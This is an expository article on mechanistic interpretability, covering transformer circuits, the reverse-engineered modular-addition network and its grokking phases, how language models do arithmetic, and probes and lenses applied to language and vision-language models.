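# Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering neural networks, from language models to multimodal models

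## What mechanistic interpretability is, and the models it studies

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained artificial neural network performs by studying its weights and activations. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that the network computes internally while it processes a particular input. An automatic procedure called gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on a training objective. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Such a model can translate a paragraph or describe a photograph, but its developers cannot list the steps it follows because they did not write them.

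### The aim

Chris Olah, who coined the field's name and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering software. A compiler turns readable source code into a binary, a long string of instructions for a processor. An engineer who has only the binary can still work backwards, slowly, to a readable account of the program. In a November 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah said he wants to do the same to neural networks. In his comparison, the weights are the binary, the activations are the memory the program works on, and the job is to "figure out what algorithms are running". Researchers have to study weights and activations together, because they can't make much sense of an instruction without knowing what is in the memory it operates on.

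The comparison also explains why researchers look inside networks. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, so researchers can't test them all. Reverse engineers of ordinary software have the same problem, but they can study the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, that a network's weights are a finite description in the same sense. He warns that people often want a short explanation, but should expect this work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

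The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a binary comes from source code that somebody wrote and others could in principle understand, while a trained network never had source code. Olah told Fridman that developers grow networks rather than program them, and he concludes that researchers should not decide in advance what they will find, since "gradient descent is smarter than you". There is also no guarantee that they will find a compact, readable algorithm. Whether one exists is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one part of a network to another.

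Olah still holds to the larger version of the goal. In his notes in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he lists several remaining obstacles to "having a mechanistic understanding of neural networks", followed by the final task of actually understanding the network. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), distinguishes the field from other work on explaining AI systems by this same ambition for comprehensive reverse engineering and by its strong concern for safety.

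### The contrast with saliency maps

When Olah named this work, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map. Suppose a network takes an image x and computes a score S for the class "dog". The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Laid over the image, it might highlight the dog's head. Olah objects that even a perfectly accurate saliency map shows only which parts of the image mattered, not how the network gets from those pixels to "dog". The map also holds only for that image and very similar ones.

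Some maps were also inaccurate. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, until no trained weights remained. A map that reflects what the network learned should degrade as this happens. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. With two other methods, a picture of a bird stayed recognisable through several rounds of randomisation, although the positive and negative values in the map were scrambled almost at once. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, and both methods also passed a second test, which compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels.

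The evidence of 2018 therefore counts against particular methods and against judging a map by eye, but it does not rule out gradients as a tool. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since taken them up again. Olah's objection defines the field, and it does not depend on those failures.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Recovering an algorithm requires some idea of what its parts are. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed three claims about these parts in *Zoom In*, an essay written at OpenAI, and labelled the claims speculative. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and noted that Schwann's third was badly wrong.

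"Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Each neuron, or hidden unit, in a layer has a single activation value, and the layer's values together form a vector. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors. In the easy case the direction corresponds to one neuron, but in harder cases it is a weighted combination of many, partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

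The essay's main examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. One early layer contains a family of curve detectors. Each fires for curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues checked this in seven ways. For example, they generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. They drew artificial curves at different angles. They also rotated real photographs and saw one detector's activity fall as its neighbour's rose. In another check, they wrote a set of weights by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and found that the handmade detector behaved much like the original. This check is demanding because a vague or mistaken account of the mechanism would not tell them what weights to write.

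Directions are useful units because they can be added together. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". In the July 2024 notes, Olah made the idea more precise by calling a representation linear if the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors, and a stronger presence of a feature by scaling its vector up. Under this definition, a feature can have more than one dimension. He regards the hypothesis that networks mostly work this way as well supported but open to refutation. The word "feature" is still hard to define. In his 2022 note, Olah tried several definitions, including whatever a network would ideally give a neuron of its own if it had enough neurons, but none fully satisfied him.

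The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features, or of larger components, that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and one can see from its incoming weights that it responds to windows in the upper part of the field of view and wheels in the lower part. A longer circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads. It has mirror-image pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron that responds to either. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found this solution, because the network could have used a simpler one that detected fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement. Such claims are narrow but testable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

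The third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay described its evidence for this as anecdotal. Curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, had been found in four different image classifiers. By 2024 Olah could add that neuroscientists had looked for the texture-boundary detectors in rodents and found them, though he still described the larger idea as speculation from a few data points. If universality holds, researchers can apply what they learn about one network to others, and could in time compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it mostly fails, they will have to start again with each important new model.

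### How a transformer computes

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image. Language models are transformers, and so are most multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's arithmetic in a form suited to reverse engineering, and most later work uses it.

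A transformer receives its input as tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it without overwriting what was there. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, moves information between positions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. At any one position, the vector after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

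final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

The final vector is a sum, so each score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. This makes it possible to calculate how much a particular head in a particular layer added to the score for "Paris". The simplest term in the sum comes from the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which involves no layers. This path carries information only about the current token, so it can at most reflect which tokens tend to follow that one, for example by raising the score for "Obama" after "Barack".

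An attention head does two separable things. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. The head's output at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from a source position and in what form it adds this at the destination, while the attention weights A_ij set how much it takes from each position. To compute these weights, the head uses two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, which produce a "query" vector at position i and a "key" vector at position j. The better the two vectors match, the larger A_ij is. In a language model, position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because separate matrices control attention and copying, an analyst can study which tokens a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

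An MLP layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix to produce a wider row of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. MLP layers have been harder to reverse-engineer than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They wrote that they had had much less success with MLPs, and considered themselves a very long way from fully reverse-engineering a large model.

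The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. This is one reason to suspect that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons or dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In theory, the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful coordinates. However, a 2023 entry in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's running collection of interpretability papers, reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this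 to the optimiser used in training.

### Multimodal designs

Multimodal models differ in what they take in and what they produce, and the difference decides which methods carry over from text.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | an image, or a text | one vector for each |
| Language model with a vision encoder | images and text | text |
| Text-to-image diffusion model | a text prompt and random noise | an image |
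| Model trained on several modalities from the start | images and text in one sequence | text, images or both |

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training step. An image encoder and a text encoder compute a vector for each of N images and their N captions. Of the N² possible image-caption pairs, N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the correct pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. After training, a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have vectors that are close together. CLIP can therefore classify images into categories it wasn't trained on, by comparing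 each image with a caption for every category and choosing the nearest. CLIP doesn't generate text, however, so methods that work by turning activations into next-word predictions can't be used on it.

CLIP's image encoder is also used in vision-language models (VLMs). In the common type of VLM, developers connect a vision encoder to an existing language model through a small network called the projector. LLaVA, the model presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple example. A CLIP encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. A single trainable matrix then maps these vectors to the size of the language model's word embeddings. The resulting vectors are called image tokens, and each represents a region of the image. The language model, Vicuna, receives them in the same sequence as the words. More recent accounts, such as *From Pixels to Prompts*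 (2026), describe the projector as a small MLP. Developers first train only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. Using captioned images, the projector learns to produce vectors from which the language model can reproduce the caption. Other models use more complex connectors, but their parts have similar roles.

This arrangement is convenient for interpretability because everything after the projector happens inside an ordinary language model. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, conclude that methods for language models transfer with moderate adjustments. Image tokens are harder to interpret because, unlike word tokens, they are vectors that match no entry in the vocabulary. Researchers need another way to describe what they contain.

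Diffusion models work in the opposite direction, from text to image. During training, developers add random noise to images and train a network to predict that noise so it can be removed. Stable Diffusion, whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), saves computing time by working on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how it generates an image. A text encoder, typically CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors, and the program creates a latent of pure random noise. A denoising network takes the noisy latent, the current step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise to remove. This repeats until the latent is clean, and a decoder then expands it into a picture. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, a variant of attention in which image positions receive information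 from prompt positions. Researchers can therefore map which regions of the image attend to each word of the prompt.

This design differs from a language model in two ways. First, both run repeatedly on their own output, but a language model adds a token each time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, while a diffusion model revises the whole latent. An explanation of any part of the picture may therefore have to cover all the steps. Second, the denoiser in the earlier Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that shrinks the latent and enlarges it again, with no single residual stream running through it. Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer.

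Developers of the remaining models train one transformer on text and images together from the start, rather than building on a finished language model. These models may have no clear boundary between "vision" and "language". Interpretability also offers the least insight into them. Lin and colleagues discuss an overlapping group, single transformers that both interpret and generate images, but set it aside because, as of early 2025, they knew of no mechanistic studies of such models.

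### From image classifiers to language models and back

The field started with images. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights, and the OpenAI group published its results as the Circuits thread, a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Machine learning was then largely about computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any conference on computational linguistics.

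As language models took off, many researchers turned to studying them. Olah and several of his collaborators moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 the paper by Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits programme to transformers. Specialists in language processing had already been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016, and had held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering methods that the specialists had long since developed and criticised. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight.

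The word "mechanistic" has become less precise. Saphra and Wiegreffe find it used for research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, for any research that looks at a network's internals, for any work by a particular community with roots in AI safety, and for all of interpretability. The strict causal sense is closest to what Olah meant in 2020. Much of the work now called mechanistic does not meet that standard, so it is important to check whether a given result came from intervening on the network or only observing it.

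Researchers returned to images by studying models that combine them with text. While still at OpenAI, Olah had examined CLIP and found neurons that respond to both a person's face and their written name. In May 2024 his group at Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, some of which also responded to a concept in both pictures and words, as he described in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. Meanwhile, academic groups were trying methods built for language models on LLaVA, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. By early 2025 Lin and colleagues had enough of this work to survey, but they found that researchers still understood substantially less about multimodal models than about language models.

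## A small network fully reverse-engineered: modular addition

The standard example of a reverse-engineered network is a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network, studied its weights and activations to work out how it adds, and used the result to explain a puzzling event in its training.

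### The task and the puzzle

The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. It must output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each number is a separate token with its own embedding vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7.

There are 113² = 12,769 possible problems. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The transformer has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and it has no layer normalisation. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

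The network soon answered all the training problems correctly while still failing on the test problems, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

### The algorithm

The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. It gives the number a the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The frequency is how many times the numbers wind around the circle as they go from 0 to 113. Since a full turn leads back to the starting point, adding angles adds modulo 113.

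The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few values of k.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
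4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the total is the score for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For every frequency, that happens at c = a + b mod 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a fixed matrix can't do. An attention head can, because it multiplies an attention weight by a vector taken from the source token, and both vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them gives the products in the identities. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

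For a = 50 and b = 70, the sum is 120, which is 7 modulo 113. With k = 14, the number 50 maps to 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which leaves 22 steps, or 70.1°, after removing whole turns. Similarly, 70 maps to 76 steps, or 242.1°. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for the first angle, and −0.468 and −0.884 for the second. The identities then give cos(w(a+b)) = 0.672 and sin(w(a+b)) = −0.741, which is the point at 98 steps. The candidate 7 is also at 14 × 7 = 98 steps, so its score is 1.

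But 112 sits at 99 steps and scores 0.998. If the network used only this frequency, slight noise could make it answer 112. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently around the circle, so a candidate that is close at one frequency may be far away at another. The network in the paper uses five frequencies. If they all have equal weight, the scores are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
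|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 112 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 104 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

Frequency 35 is enough to rule out 112. But 104 scores well on both frequencies 14 and 35, and its score doesn't clearly drop until frequency 52 is included.

### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the network works this way. They first looked for periodic structure using a Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves of different frequencies. The embedding matrix has substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention weights, the neurons' activations and the final scores are periodic too. This shows that the network contains the periodic components the algorithm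 needs, but not how it uses them.

Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix of weights from the neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55% of its size. The researchers then measured the MLP layer's activations along each of these directions. If the account is right, these activations should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and those functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the two largest terms are 44.6·cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6·sin(wa)sin(wb), whose opposite signs and nearly equal sizes match the trigonometric identity for cos(w(a+b)). A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores that the network produces over all inputs.

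The third line of evidence comes from single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation.

Finally, the researchers used ablation, removing or replacing parts of the computation to see what depends on them. They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answers. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

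| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else improves it. The part the algorithm doesn't explain therefore seems to be mostly noise. These results are much stronger evidence for the algorithm than a good fit alone, because a formula can describe activations that the network never uses.

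Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with other frequencies. The researchers also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the prime, and all the networks that generalised under weight decay still used this algorithm.

### What happens during grokking

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and reveals a coming change in behaviour before ordinary test scores do. Nanda and colleagues built two from their knowledge of the algorithm. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only a constant and the parts of the output scores that the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when they remove only the key frequencies. This removal should disable the trigonometric circuit but not the memorised answers, which should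 be spread over many frequencies.

Up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is solving the training problems without the key frequencies. The paper calls this phase memorisation.

Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training loss and test loss both stay flat during this phase, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies more and more on the trigonometric circuit, even on problems it had memorised. Restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink.

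The third phase, cleanup, lasts until about epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorised solution, and the weights shrink sharply. Test loss suddenly drops during this phase, after the network has already formed the circuit.

The proposed explanation is that memorisation needs more weight for every additional training example, while the general algorithm needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough data, weight decay therefore favours the algorithm. The experiments fit this account. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok, and their excluded loss did not rise. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that Varma and colleagues developed a similar theory in 2023 and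 used it to predict a new effect, "ungrokking", which they then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller dataset.

The progress measures have a practical weakness, because the researchers could compute them only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come. More than three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still says that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

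Later work suggests that parts of the algorithm appear very early. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks without attention, some of them trained on so many wrong answers that they never generalised. The phases of their waves (how far each wave is shifted along the number line) were already correctly related to one another. Idealised networks built from these phases reached 95.8% accuracy, while the originals scored 0.40%. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. That may be too strong, since they supplied the clean waveforms themselves and the original networks couldn't use the phases.

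It is less clear why training produces waves at all. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on each one's initial strength and how well its phases were aligned. This would explain why different starting weights lead to different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that analysing the weights as waves from the outset assumes part of what needs explaining.

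### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks trained on the same task sometimes learn different algorithms, contrary to what universality predicts. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. An ordinary transformer learned the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version with constant attention, in which the heads give a and b the same weight whatever their values. This removes the easy way of multiplying, and the network learned a different algorithm.

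It still places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The pair 7 and 11 also gives 6 modulo 12, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Each answer thus corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the researchers call this algorithm the Pizza. It needs only an absolute value, which an MLP layer can easily compute. Its score for c is

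|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 are, their midpoint is at the centre and the factor is zero, so the network can't use this circle to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. As predicted, accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

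The researchers then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks with little attention mostly learned Pizzas, and those with more learned Clocks, with a sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. All the networks compared had perfect test accuracy, so their answers couldn't be used to tell which algorithm they had learned.

Many of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. This limits how far Nanda and colleagues' result generalises, even for the same task.

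Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out this gap and fills it for Pizza networks, where the MLP layer has to double an angle because the midpoint gives only half the angle of a + b. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase, and its output weights follow a wave with twice that phase. Adding up the neurons' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)).

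When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%. They also wanted to prove a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input, since that would show that they had simplified the layer. The best limit they could prove was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The overall scores of their main Pizza network matched the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. The neurons carry a weaker second wave at double the frequency, which helps in exactly the cases where a Pizza fails.

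*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 12 that leaves remainder 2 after division by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, it must be 5. Similarly, each neuron in the networks responds to a set of possible answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every set. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Experiments with Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention matched this prediction.

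Universality therefore holds here for the broad strategy but not always for the detailed circuit, which can change with a small change in architecture. Editing the weights or predicting particular errors requires knowing the detailed circuit.

### How language models add

Some of the same structure appears in large language models, which nobody designed to do modular arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights each. Asked to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

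In these models, the activation for a number combines a straight line, which represents the number's rough size, with circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers call this shape a helix. The period-10 circle represents the last digit, and the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even. These periods suit ordinary decimal numbers, whereas the frequencies in the small networks varied from one training run to the next.

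To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the one at a from a run on a + b. This raised the score of the answer to a + b by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of components and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses for addition. It performed worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

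Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into the answer. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that creates the new helix. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities. They also found weaker evidence for the a + b helix in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Their explanation is therefore less complete than the one for the small network.

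Other researchers doubt that there is a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who hold that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics carried by particular neurons. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes something like a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats whether models use an algorithm or heuristics as a long-standing open question. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the property of ending in 6 has period 10, so a model could use the circles to build its lookup tables.

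*Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers a reason why the circles appear. In models trained from scratch on addition, the outcome depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circles. If the answer fits in a single token, the model can solve the task in several ways, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser.

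*Close enough?* (2026) describes work showing that model families share these wave-like representations, and that arithmetic is more accurate when the answer's representation is closer to a clean wave. When models get sums of around ten digits wrong, they tend to be off by one. The reported explanation is that noise pushes the model's internal signal for a carry across the boundary between two digits.

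## Reading information out of activations: probes, lenses and text descriptions

Nanda and colleagues could explain nearly every step of their modular-addition network. With a language model of many billions of weights, researchers usually start with the narrower question of what information a particular activation contains. A probe tests for one property that the researcher chooses in advance. A lens turns the activation into a ranked list of words, and the newest methods turn it into a paragraph of English.

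### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a text is about France. She runs the model on many texts, records the activation h at one layer, and labels each text yes or no. She then trains a small classifier on these pairs:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model. With two-dimensional activations, training might give w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. For the activation h = (2.0, 0.5), the sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the text is about France.

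If the probe also works on new texts, the layer contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes probes as easy to run but correlational for this reason. A text about France tends to mention French names, and these leave traces in the activations whether or not any later layer relies on them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. If a probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Probes are also limited to information that researchers thought to look for.

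### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which normally converts the final residual stream into word scores, and applies it at an earlier layer:

scores = W_U · norm(h)

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

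Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, whose rows in W_U are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". Ignoring normalisation, each word's score is the dot product of its row with the residual stream. If the residual stream is (0.2, 1.0) at layer 5, the scores are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, so "the" ranks first. If it is (2.0, 0.5) at layer 20, the scores are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, so "Paris" ranks first with a probability of 79%. An analyst would conclude that the answer emerged between the two layers.

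That conclusion assumes that both layers use the same coordinates. This is roughly true near the end of the network, because each layer only adds to a running vector. Earlier layers may represent Paris with a different direction, which later layers convert. A list of meaningless words from an early layer may therefore mean only that the lens doesn't work there. The lens also shares the probe's main weakness, which is that the model may not use a word that the lens can decode.

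### What an image token decodes to

Researchers know what kind of output a lens should produce for text, because the model's task at every text position is to predict a word. It is less clear what a lens should produce for image tokens, which don't correspond to words. In models like LLaVA, training never requires a prediction at the image positions. Decoding an image token's vector might give the name of an object, the colour of a patch, or nothing meaningful.

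In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) investigated this in LLaVA 1.5, which divides each image into 576 patches. They first asked whether the model keeps information about an object in the image tokens that cover it or in "register" tokens, background tokens with unusually long vectors that seem to hold information about the whole image.

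They started with photographs containing one small instance of an object, covering about 2–4% of the picture. To rule out guesses from the surroundings, they kept only the 4,318 images where the model named the object correctly but failed when noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, and asked the model to describe the picture or to say whether the object was there. For a third test, they wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?" for 100 images. The table shows what share of the model's correct answers became wrong.

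| Image tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Question about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Covering the object, plus adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about an object is thus mostly in and around where the object appears. The large difference between the first two rows shows that this information extends beyond the object's outline. The result for register tokens is weaker evidence than the other results, because each image had only about three of these tokens.

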